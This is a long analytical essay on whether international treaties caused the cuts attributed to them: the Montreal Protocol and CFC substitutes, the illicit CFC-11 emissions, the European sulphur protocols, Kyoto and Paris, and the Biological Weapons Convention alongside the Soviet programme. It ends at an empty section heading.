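In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) studied the CFC cuts that countries made before the Montreal Protocol's limits took effect. The size of the cuts rose almost in proportion to national income, as one would expect if each country were simply cutting as much as it could afford. Murdoch and Sandler argued that the treaty's first targets were consistent with voluntary action.

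Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that most of the emissions data in the earlier study were estimates the compilers had used to fill gaps. The estimation method seems to have created the link between income and cuts. When he repeated the analysis with figures countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme, the cuts were smaller and the proportional relationship disappeared.

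Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in the same issue with *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*. They argued that their data were the right ones for testing a theory about decisions, because governments could respond only to the information they had at the time. They also disputed that the estimates had created the correlation, and warned that the UN figures might include stockpiles. Large producers probably stored CFCs before switching their factories to substitutes, so their real use may have fallen by more or less than the UN figures show.

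Their first argument is weak. If the compilers did estimate a country's emissions partly from its income, income and cuts would be linked in the data whatever governments believed. The point about stockpiles is fair, but it only makes the UN figures less certain and doesn't restore the original result.

Better data would not settle whether companies made the early cuts in CFC production voluntarily. They knew from the signing of the Protocol in September 1987 that limits were coming, and may have made some of the cuts to prepare for them. Much of the early reduction probably came after the signing, since world production was still growing until 1987.

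### Were the substitutes already available?

The simplest sceptical argument, made by the *New York Times* in 2002, is that the treaty succeeded largely because substitutes for CFCs were readily available. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun to switch. The argument has some merit. Chemists had known about the most promising molecules since the 1930s, and companies already sold one of them, HCFC-22, in large quantities. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and restarted the work in 1986, a year before the treaty.

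Once possible substitutes for CFCs were known, companies still had to find out whether the new chemicals were toxic, how to make them cheaply and how to adapt equipment designed for CFCs. HCFC-22, for example, was too toxic for many uses other than foam.

Dugoua tested the argument by counting patents and scientific articles. She searched American patents and 1.8 million articles from Elsevier journals for all the names of the 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of them. Few of these dated from before 1987, and there was no sign of an upward trend in patents up to that point.

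For her comparison group she used chemicals that American law lists as hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde. From this list she picked the 28 whose counts had moved most like those of the substitutes before 1987. The effect of the treaty is then the change in the substitutes minus the change in the comparison group:

effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

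By this method, each substitute gained about 21 extra patents a year from 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400% over the previous average of 5.4. Articles rose by more than 500%.

Those figures are probably too high. Nearly 40% of the patents mention more than one substitute, so the method counts many of them more than once. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 molecules as one and compared them with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of pollutants that she built to match the substitutes' record up to 1985. By this comparison, patents rose by about 135% and articles by about 180%. These effects are still large, and the second method gives a better estimate of their size.

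She also checked whether companies had finished the research before 1987 and kept it secret. If they had, they would have rushed to patent it before their competitors once the treaty made the substitutes valuable. But monthly patent counts rose only gradually in the two years after the signing. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, filed a few patents that later inventors cited often, so they probably had a head start on some technologies. Most of their patents came after 1989, though. Of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before.

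Consumers might have pushed companies to act after pictures of the ozone hole became famous. To test this, Dugoua looked at six CFC substitutes used only in places consumers don't see, such as large industrial chillers. Patents rose sharply for almost all of these too.

The ozone hole itself is harder to rule out as an explanation. The comparison chemicals show what would have happened without any concern about ozone, not what would have happened with the hole but no treaty. Without a treaty, the evidence of March 1988 might still have led the United States and a few other governments to regulate on their own, and companies might have started research in expectation of it. Research that DuPont restarted in 1986 would also have produced some patents in 1988 or 1989 even if governments had not signed. Dugoua notes that her estimate covers everything that followed the signing, including the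 later amendments and national laws, so the 135% is better read as the effect of the whole international response than of the 1987 text.

Without a treaty, the United States added no major limits on other uses of CFCs for nine years after its aerosol ban, and patents on substitutes stayed flat. Congress acted only in 1990, when it had a treaty to carry out. This makes a quick and complete phase-out by countries acting alone seem unlikely, though Congress might still have acted after 1988 without a treaty.

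### How a modest target makes a stricter one possible

In Barrett's theory, the cost of cutting emissions is fixed. But when a rule makes a product more expensive to use, companies invest in ways to do without it, a response economists call induced innovation. If the first cuts lower the cost of later ones in this way, a treaty that changes little at first may change a lot later.

The 1987 target was modest, and companies could meet much of it by leaking less, recycling and replacing CFCs where that was easy. Negotiators had tried for a full ban and failed, partly because industry lobbied against it. But the target was binding and the trade restrictions made it credible, so companies expected CFCs to become steadily scarcer. They also knew their competitors would face the same limits, which made it safer to invest in research on substitutes. As that research succeeded, a full ban looked affordable,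 and by 1990 governments could agree on one.

In the model above, suppose that *r* starts at 10 and the first round of cuts lowers it to 1. Countries acting alone would have cut 9% before the treaty, but they would now cut 50%. An economist who measures the costs at this point will greatly underestimate how much the treaty mattered, because the costs are low partly thanks to the treaty. The sceptics' observation that phasing out CFCs turned out to be cheap is therefore consistent with both views. The relevant cost is the one expected in 1987, when companies did not accept that a full phase-out was possible.

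Falkner gives the companies a larger role. In his account, the decisive moment came in March 1988, when DuPont announced that it would support a complete end to CFC production. The announcement came within days of a NASA panel's report on ozone loss, but the report didn't oblige DuPont to act, and most companies that used CFCs still wanted to keep the 1987 limits. Hoechst, the largest German producer, followed in December 1988, and in 1989 the European Community and the United States both backed a phase-out by 2000.

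Leaving the CFC business was fairly painless for DuPont and Hoechst, since CFCs made up about 2% of DuPont's revenue and 0.5% of Hoechst's. But neither would likely have given them up alone, because competitors would have taken its customers. For this reason, Hoechst asked the German government to push for the same limits across Europe. The treaty made leaving much less risky for both companies, though it didn't dictate their decisions.

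### Some uses would have ended anyway

Falkner shows that companies using CFCs responded to the treaty at very different speeds, so the treaty's effect probably differed from one use to another.

The treaty was least necessary for spray cans. American companies had stopped using CFCs in them by the late 1970s. European companies had resisted the change for a decade, but within two years of the treaty they were switching to hydrocarbons, which cost less than the chemical industry's new propellants. Some companies had begun to advertise their sprays as "ozone friendly", and the others followed. The treaty probably brought this change forward by some years, but it could plausibly have happened eventually without one.

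Electronics companies had said they couldn't manage without CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, and the US military required its suppliers to use it. Then in 1988 AT&T and a smaller company, Petroferm, announced that a solvent from natural sources could replace it. Other companies redesigned their processes so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. Companies could have found a cheap alternative earlier, but they had little reason to look for one until CFCs had a deadline.

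CFCs were hardest to phase out in refrigeration and air conditioning. These industries' use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990, while other industries were cutting theirs. Manufacturers waited for chemical companies to supply replacements, and the first ones, such as HCFC-22, also damaged ozone, though less. Hydrocarbon refrigerants already existed, but manufacturers rejected them until Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build ten refrigerators with them in 1992. By 1996, 90% of new household refrigerators in Germany used hydrocarbon refrigerants.

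CFCs would probably have disappeared from most spray cans and perhaps, more slowly, from electronics. They would have been much less likely to disappear from the world's refrigerators, where demand was growing fastest and the replacements cost more.

### What "world avoided" models measure

NOAA's comparison of the real world with one without the Montreal Protocol is what atmospheric scientists call a "world avoided" model. Such models are good evidence of how dangerous unrestrained growth in CFC use would have been, but they don't measure the treaty's effect, because their results depend on an assumed growth rate.

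The table shows how much the assumption matters by giving the production that would have followed by 2020 under four possible growth rates, each applied from 1987.

| Assumed change in production per year | Production in 2020 compared with 1987 |
|---|---|
| +6.15%, the average for 1983–1987 | 7.2 times |
| +3%, as in NOAA's comparison | 2.7 times |
| No change | Equal |
| −3.5%, the average for 1974–1982 | 0.3 times |

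Declared production for the uses the treaty restricts was close to zero by 2020, so the right-hand column shows roughly what the treaty prevented that year under each assumption. The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest.

Neither the fall in CFC production between 1974 and 1982 nor the growth after 1983 is a plausible guide to what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. The fall came mostly from spray cans, and a country can't repeat the reduction it gets from banning them. The growth may have been partly a response to the coming treaty. Negotiators usually set cuts as a percentage of past production, so a country that expects a treaty can gain by producing more beforehand. Auffhammer and colleagues modelled the United States and the other producers as two players, each reacting to the other's output. Between 1958 and 1974, the others produced about 1.06 extra tonnes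 for each extra American tonne. Between 1983 and 1987, they produced 1.78, while American producers became less aggressive. The researchers estimate that these changes added about 200,000 tonnes of CFCs before the treaty, or roughly 1% of all the CFCs ever made.

The researchers attribute this shift to anticipation of the treaty, but their own figures suggest that most of it had other causes. The response of the other producers had already risen to 1.69 between 1975 and 1982, when no treaty was expected. The researchers think foreign companies were then taking over markets that American producers had lost. Only the small further rise from 1.69 to 1.78 came while governments were negotiating, and with only thirty years of data, it could easily be noise.

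A more cautious comparison is with a world where the chemicals stayed at their peak instead of growing. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 covered 25 million square kilometres on average at the height of the season. With the chemical levels of 2000, it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger, according to Paul Newman, a NASA ozone scientist quoted by NOAA (2026). This difference is much smaller than in the "world avoided", and it doesn't depend on a forecast of what companies would have done. But the comparison still attributes the whole decline in the chemicals since 2000 to the treaty, including any part that would have happened anyway.

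### The illicit CFC-11

The clearest sign that CFCs would not have disappeared on their own is that emissions of CFC-11 rose long after the phase-out, despite the worldwide ban. The gas leaves the atmosphere slowly, and its concentration had been falling steadily since the 1990s. After 2012, NOAA scientists, who measure it at stations around the world, saw the decline slow by about half. Leaks from old foam should have been shrinking, so someone was probably making CFC-11 again. In 2018 the scientists reported that the new emissions, about 13,000 tonnes a year, seemed to come from eastern Asia.

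Researchers narrowed down the source using two other monitoring stations, on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Air that reached them from eastern China carried bursts of extra CFC-11. By combining the measurements with wind records, researchers traced the emissions mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and estimated that eastern China accounted for 40 to 60% of the worldwide increase. Nobody has located all of the rest, partly because other regions have few stations.

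Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, many of whom admitted using CFC-11, saying it was cheaper than the legal alternative and made better foam. So a quarter of a century after the treaty, some companies still preferred CFCs when they thought they wouldn't be caught. Without a ban, many more would presumably have used them.

The Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal plants and promised better monitoring. World emissions of CFC-11 fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise. Other governments did not need to use the trade restrictions. China had publicly accepted an obligation, and scientists could check from abroad whether the emissions had stopped.

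The new production was missing from the reports the treaty requires, since a government can't declare what it doesn't know about. Scientists detected the violation because they had been measuring the air for decades, and it still took them about six years. A violator whose emissions blew over an ocean without monitoring stations might have gone undetected for longer.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

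The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep to their present policies, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 edition, due at the end of the year according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), may revise these dates.

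A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992 (WMO 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, even though levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had hardly changed. NOAA's scientists attribute the larger hole to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, and still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

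The treaty also deliberately exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because its negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) project that 3.6% will escape (summarised in IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*). Use of these raw materials rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to the trade publication Refindustry, partly because companies need them to make the HFCs that replaced CFCs. Without new limits, the extra emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes, where most people live, by 6 to 11 years.

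## How much have agreements cut air pollution and greenhouse gases?

Members of the Montreal Protocol could stop trading CFCs with outsiders and pay poorer members to comply. The European treaties on acid rain and the Kyoto and Paris climate treaties carry no comparable penalty. Even so, Europe's emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, fell from about 55 million tonnes in 1980 to 15 million in 2004. But world greenhouse gas emissions are still rising. The difference seems to come mostly from how cheaply countries could replace the polluting fuels.

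### Sulphur cuts that came before the treaty

Sulphur dioxide comes mainly from burning coal and oil. Winds can carry it hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid, and by the 1970s it was killing fish in Scandinavian lakes. In 1979 European and North American governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which set no numerical limits. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 added the first binding limits on sulphur, and its members promised to cut their emissions to at least 30% below the 1980 level by 1993. The Oslo Protocol of 1994 replaced the flat rate with a separate ceiling for each country, based partly on how much acid the land downwind could absorb.

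All 21 members of the Helsinki Protocol met its target for cutting sulphur emissions, and together they cut them by more than half by 1993, according to InforMEA, a UN website on environmental treaties. But many had met the target before they signed. Emissions figures in *Twenty-five years of continuous sulphur dioxide emission reduction in Europe* (Vestreng, Myhre and colleagues, 2007) show that nine members were already at least 30% below their 1980 level, the cut the protocol required, in 1985. *Common versus Differentiated Goals in the Face of Between-Country Inequities* (Forster, 2010) cites a count of ten by 1985 and thirteen by 1987, when the protocol took effect. According to the protocol's preamble (UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, 1985), some governments had already decided on cuts of this size.

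The table uses the figures from Vestreng and colleagues for three members and four countries that stayed out.

| Country | Joined Helsinki? | Change in emissions, 1980–1985 | Change in emissions, 1980–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | −53% | −70% |
| Netherlands | Yes | −47% | −74% |
| Sweden | Yes | −46% | −84% |
| Britain | No | −23% | −52% |
| Ireland | No | −37% | −27% |
| Poland | No | +5% | −42% |
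| Greece | No | +25% | +34% |

Members generally did better than non-members, which could be because the protocol worked or because countries joined when the target was easy for them. Britain refused to join and still cut its emissions by more than half.

In *Changes in European greenhouse gas and air pollutant emissions 1960–2010*, Rafaj, Amann and colleagues (2014) attribute three quarters of Western Europe's decline in sulphur dioxide to cleaner fuels and lower energy use per unit of output. France began replacing oil-fired power stations with nuclear ones after the 1973 oil crisis, mainly to depend less on imported oil. Britain's power companies switched from coal to cheap natural gas after the government privatised them in 1990.

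Governments also required power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. West Germany passed its main air pollution law in 1974, five years before the convention, and tightened its rules in the early 1980s, when reports that acid rain was killing the country's forests alarmed Germans.

Countries also had selfish reasons to cut sulphur emissions. Murdoch and Sandler point out in *A Tale of Two Collectives* (1994) that sulphur tends to land near its source, so a country that cleans up its power stations gets much of the benefit itself. Power stations and factories produced about 85% of sulphur emissions in 1980, and a few hundred power stations are much easier to regulate than millions of cars.

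### Why studies of the sulphur protocols disagree

Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, compared members of the protocol with non-members among 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994, and tried to account for countries having chosen whether to join. Members' emissions fell significantly, but the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

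Aakvik and Tjøtta used a longer record, covering 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They estimated how much faster emissions fell after each protocol in countries that ratified it than in countries that did not. In a 2007 version of their paper, the estimate for Helsinki was about 6% a year when they ignored countries' earlier trends. It dropped to 3.1%, with a standard error of 2.1 points, when they let each country have its own underlying growth rate. The estimate for Oslo was 4%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Neither the 3.1% nor the 4% estimate differs clearly from zero.

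They then assigned 1,000 imaginary protocols to random countries to see how often chance alone would produce such results. The Helsinki estimate was significant with some ways of drawing the imaginary protocols but not with others. In the published version, *Do collective actions clear common air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011), each country's underlying trend could also curve over time, and neither protocol had a significant effect.

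The 2007 estimate for Helsinki was not small, though. A reduction of 3.1% a year over the eight years from 1986 to 1993 adds up to

1 − e^(−0.031 × 8) ≈ 22%.

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, presents the same figure as evidence that the protocol worked. As Dugoua did for the CFC substitutes, she built a synthetic control for each member from countries outside the protocol with similar emissions trends before 1980. Unlike the earlier researchers, she could use countries outside Europe, which were less likely to have copied the members' policies or technology. In 1990, the members emitted 22% less than their synthetic controls.

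Isaksen criticises Aakvik and Tjøtta for fitting a separate trend line to each country, because these trends can absorb the treaty's effect. If a treaty makes emissions fall steadily for fifteen years, the model may treat much of the fall as something that would have happened anyway. Isaksen reran their analysis and found that the trends were the main reason for its small estimate.

Her own result depends on the starting date. The whole gap opened between 1980 and 1985, when it reached 23%. When she measured from 1987, the year the protocol took effect, the estimate was small and statistically insignificant. She argues that governments acted early because the 1979 convention was aimed mainly at sulphur, and because countries that knew 1980 would be the baseline had reason to start cutting. She acknowledges that countries whose emissions were already falling may instead have been more willing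 to ratify.

The second interpretation is hard to rule out, because countries chose whether to join after most of the measured effect had occurred. Suppose some countries halve their emissions between 1980 and 1985 by building nuclear power stations, then gladly sign a treaty that asks for a 30% cut. A synthetic control that matches them perfectly up to 1980 will still show a large gap by 1985, even if the treaty changed nothing. Britain, Spain and Poland had also signed the 1979 convention, so the convention alone can't explain why the members cut more. The negotiations probably sped up some governments' plans, but 22% is more likely to be the maximum effect than the best estimate.

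The evidence that the Oslo Protocol cut pollution is no stronger. In an economic model by Finus and Tjøtta, which Isaksen describes, the protocol's ceilings were very close to what each country would have chosen in its own interest.

### The collapse of Soviet-bloc industry

Western Europe made about three quarters of the continent's cuts in sulphur dioxide in the 1980s. In the 1990s eastern countries made about 80% of them, and Europe's total emissions fell much faster. Vestreng and colleagues attribute the eastern cuts first to the recession that followed the end of central planning, when factories closed and power stations burned less coal. The eastern economies began to recover from about 1995, but sulphur emissions kept falling because power stations installed scrubbers or switched to gas. An economic collapse can therefore have a lasting effect on emissions if new equipment replaces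 the old.

The same collapse made the Kyoto Protocol, a binding climate treaty of 1997, much easier to comply with. The treaty required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012, but Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level. By the time negotiators met in Kyoto, Russia's emissions had already fallen by about a third, and Ukraine's by more. Both countries could let their emissions grow for years without breaking the treaty, and they could sell the allowances they didn't use, which critics called "hot air".

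Choosing 1990 as the baseline also helped Western Europe. Germany's total for that year included East German factories and power stations that soon shut down, and Britain was about to switch to gas.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016) that all 36 countries that took part fully in Kyoto's first period complied. Only nine emitted more than their limits, and they made up the difference with credits from elsewhere. Together the 36 countries emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than the treaty allowed. The researchers estimated that "hot air", the surplus allowances of countries whose emissions had already fallen after the Soviet bloc's economic collapse, came to 2.2 billion tonnes a year.

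The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, but its emissions went far over its limit, and in December 2011 it announced that it was withdrawing. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, but it could avoid this by leaving or by not accepting another target.

### What Kyoto changed at home and abroad

Some countries still had to make an effort to meet their Kyoto targets. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. They measured each country's domestic carbon dioxide emissions and its carbon footprint, which adds the emissions from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports.

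To deal with selection, they needed something that made countries more likely to accept a Kyoto target but did not otherwise affect their emissions. They used membership of the International Criminal Court, because governments that join one multilateral treaty tend to join others. The method fails if governments that join the court also tend to adopt climate policies regardless of Kyoto, which is plausible for much of Europe.

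"Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations" estimated that a Kyoto target cut a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but left its carbon footprint unchanged, because imported emissions rose by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic ones. For example, a country that emits 100 tonnes at home and imports a net 10 tonnes in steel and other goods has a footprint of 110 tonnes. If its domestic emissions fall to 93 tonnes and its net imports rise to 17, it meets a 7% target but its footprint is still 110 tonnes. Economists call this shift of emissions abroad carbon leakage.

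China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, shortly before most countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports then grew very fast. The comparison with countries that had no target removes the part of this change that affected all countries equally. But if China's exports displaced more European than American industry, some of the apparent leakage was an effect of trade. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence of leakage from the EU's carbon market, which the EU had set up to meet its Kyoto target. Companies received most of their permits free in the market's early years, so they had little reason to move abroad.

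Two later studies used synthetic controls. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, built one for each of a group of countries with Kyoto targets and found very little evidence that the treaty had reduced emissions in the major emitters. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success*, looked at countries with targets as a group and found that their emissions were about 7% lower than they would have been without the treaty.

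These results are more compatible than they look, because a 7% effect is hard to detect in a single country, where a mild winter or a recession can move emissions by several per cent. Researchers test a synthetic control by treating each comparison country as if it had joined the treaty and checking whether the real member's gap is unusually large. Isaksen notes that this test needs at least 41 comparison countries before one country's result can be significant at the usual 5% level.

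Pooling countries makes a small effect easier to detect. Suppose 15 members each have a gap at the 30th percentile of the pretend gaps, where a lower percentile means a bigger cut. None of these results is remarkable on its own. But if the treaty did nothing and the countries were independent, their average percentile would have an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, so an average of 30 or lower would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. European countries aren't independent, though. The 2008 recession hit many of them just as Kyoto's first period began, and a pooled study that doesn't fully allow for this can mistake the recession's effect for the treaty's.

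Estimates of the Kyoto Protocol's effect also depend on the choice of comparison countries. The United States is the natural comparison for Western Europe and had no Kyoto target, but cheap shale gas was replacing coal in its power stations. By 2012 its carbon dioxide emissions from energy were about 12% below the 2005 level. Europe had no shale gas boom, so using the United States to estimate what Europe would have emitted without the treaty will understate the treaty's effect.

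Maamoun's estimate is also consistent with Aichele and Felbermayr's for domestic emissions. Kyoto probably reduced emissions inside the countries with targets by a few per cent, mostly through the policies that European governments adopted to comply. Whether it reduced the world's emissions is much less certain.

### Paris and the price of clean energy

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is legally binding, but its emissions targets are not. Each member must submit a plan, normally every five years, and report on its progress. Each member sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

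Projections of future warming have improved since then. When governments adopted the agreement, the UN Environment Programme expected their first pledges to lead to 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carry out their current pledges in full, and 2.8°C under their current policies. The 2.8°C projection is the safer guide because it doesn't rely on promises. World emissions still rose by 2.3% in 2024, and about two thirds of the members had missed the deadline for new pledges. The newest pledges had barely changed the outlook. The projection for full pledges was 0.3°C lower than the year before, but 0.1°C of that came from a change in method.

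Clean energy became much cheaper over roughly the same period. Between 2010 and 2024, the average cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90% and from onshore wind farms by about 70%, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. The cost of battery storage fell by more than 90%. Much of the drop in prices happened too early for the Paris Agreement to have caused it. Solar panels, for example, became about 80% cheaper between 2009 and 2015.

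National subsidies explain much of the fall in the price of solar power. Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 guaranteed producers a fixed price for their electricity for twenty years, which created a large market for solar panels when they were still expensive. Chinese companies, with help from local governments and state banks, built factories to supply that market. When European governments cut their subsidies and the factories had too few customers, China introduced its own national guaranteed price in 2011. China now makes most of the world's panels and installs more than any other country.

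The cost of solar panels fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributes about 60% of the decline to government policies that enlarged the market, which led companies to do more research and build bigger factories.

International agreements contributed to these subsidies but were probably not the main reason for them. Germany passed its first law guaranteeing payments for renewable electricity in 1990, two years before governments signed the UN climate convention. The more generous law of 2000 followed a change of government in 1998, when the Green Party entered the national coalition for the first time. Many of the party's supporters had opposed nuclear power since before the Kyoto Protocol, and the Chernobyl accident had strengthened their opposition. China wanted to build an export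 industry, reduce its dependence on imported fuel and clean up the air in its cities.

Kyoto made a difference mainly through the EU, which adopted national renewable energy targets partly to meet its climate commitments. The targets helped keep the renewable energy market growing after Germany had started it. Kyoto also let rich countries earn credits by paying for projects in poorer ones, including many Chinese and Indian wind farms. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues estimated that at least 52% of the credits from Indian wind farms went to projects that companies would very likely have built anyway.

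Paris may still have affected later decisions. Its five-yearly cycle gave governments a reason to announce net-zero targets around 2020 and 2021, and companies may invest more when they expect many countries to move the same way. This effect is difficult to measure because almost every state is a member, which leaves few non-members for comparison. The projections would probably have improved even without Paris, because solar power became the cheapest source of new electricity in much of the world and energy models had assumed far more coal.

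### What American withdrawal changes

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, a year after Donald Trump gave notice. The first withdrawal, from November 2020 to February 2021, was too short to show much about the effect of leaving.

The UN Environment Programme estimated that the second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in its warming projections. That estimate comes from removing the American pledge from the calculation, so it doesn't measure how much the treaty had been holding American emissions down. The United States was still a member in July 2025, but that didn't stop Congress from cutting back the tax credits for wind and solar power and ending those for electric cars. That law will probably affect emissions more than the withdrawal.

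The US withdrawal could do more harm if other governments respond by promising smaller emissions cuts, or if rich countries give poorer ones less money. It has less influence on the price of solar panels and batteries, since most of them come from China. A country that buys panels because they are cheaper than coal still has that reason to buy them after the withdrawal.

### Where the alternatives were not cheap

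Cheap alternatives have reduced emissions most in electricity, with or without a strong treaty. Steel, cement, farming and long-distance flying still lack substitutes cheap enough to spread on their own, and the Paris Agreement has done little to change these industries. Governments could subsidise substitutes there, as Germany did with solar power, but the agreement doesn't require them to.

Nitrogen oxides are a partial exception to this pattern. They also cause acid rain, and in 1980 more than half of them came from vehicles. The main remedy, the catalytic converter, added several hundred dollars to the price of a car and brought drivers little direct benefit. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required its members only to return to their 1987 emissions by 1994. Yet Isaksen estimates that members' emissions were 11% below their synthetic controls after five years and 18% below after ten. She counted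 from 1987, so the gap opened around and after the signing, unlike the gap for sulphur.

The protocol may not have caused all of this. Austria, Switzerland and Sweden already required catalytic converters in the late 1980s, and the European Community in effect required them in all new cars from 1993. Many of the Sofia members belonged to the Community, so the estimate includes the effect of its law. The protocol had no penalty for a government that missed its target, but a carmaker that ignored the European standard could not sell its new cars in the Community.

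## Did treaties end biological and chemical weapons programmes?

Tanker owners started obeying the oil pollution rules once port inspectors could see whether they complied. Two binding disarmament treaties allow a rougher comparison of rules with and without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons made from germs and toxins, and has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans weapons such as nerve gas, and its inspectors have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of them. The comparison is rough because the weapons also differ. An army needs many tonnes of nerve gas to affect a battle, and the factories and depots are hard to hide, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from one small vial.

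### Nixon's decision in 1969

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. He promised to dispose of existing stocks and to limit research to defensive work such as immunisation.

Unplanned events had drawn attention to these weapons. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was attracting criticism. Both cases involved chemicals, but the new administration reviewed chemical and biological weapons together.

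The review gave Nixon military reasons to give up germ weapons. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, also argued that germ weapons could give poor countries a cheap means of mass killing, so a country with nuclear weapons had little to gain from showing that germ weapons worked. In his statement, Nixon warned of their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

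Nixon asked for nothing in return when he gave up biological weapons, whereas George H. W. Bush invited Gorbachev to match his nuclear cuts in 1991. Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, was proposing a treaty that would ban them separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. They dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia still does.

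The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks in 1971 and 1972, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. The treaty therefore required almost nothing of the United States beyond what Nixon had already decided. But it made his decision harder to reverse, because a later president would have had to break or leave a treaty. In 1989 Congress also made it a crime for anyone in the country to develop or possess biological weapons.

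### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, its leaders approved a huge expansion of their own programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes what they built over the next two decades, including 40 to 50 research, development and production sites and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. The defence, agriculture and health ministries ran some of the sites, and others belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company. Seven or eight factories were kept ready to make thousands of tonnes of germ weapons within a year if the leadership expected a major war.

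By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Its scientists were also using genetic engineering to make germs that could resist antibiotics and get past vaccines, though the stockpile still held only ordinary strains. The weapons were sprays and small bombs for aircraft that could have reached Europe and China but, in the United States, only Alaska.

Nobody has fully explained why Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the history Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, lists the programme's purpose and intended targets among the questions the book leaves open. The dates suggest that Moscow saw an advantage in keeping weapons its rivals were giving up. If so, the convention could have made the programme more attractive to Soviet leaders.

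Soviet leaders may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. After November 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The White House learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception did not influence the decision to expand. He also notes that the Communist Party documents he obtained never mention it, but those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence of what the leaders believed in 1971. Inspections would have allowed either side to check such a claim.

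The lack of inspectors mattered again in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western scientists argued about the cause for more than a decade, and some, including Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, Meselson took a team to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that on one particular day most of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

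### Defectors and the Soviet collapse

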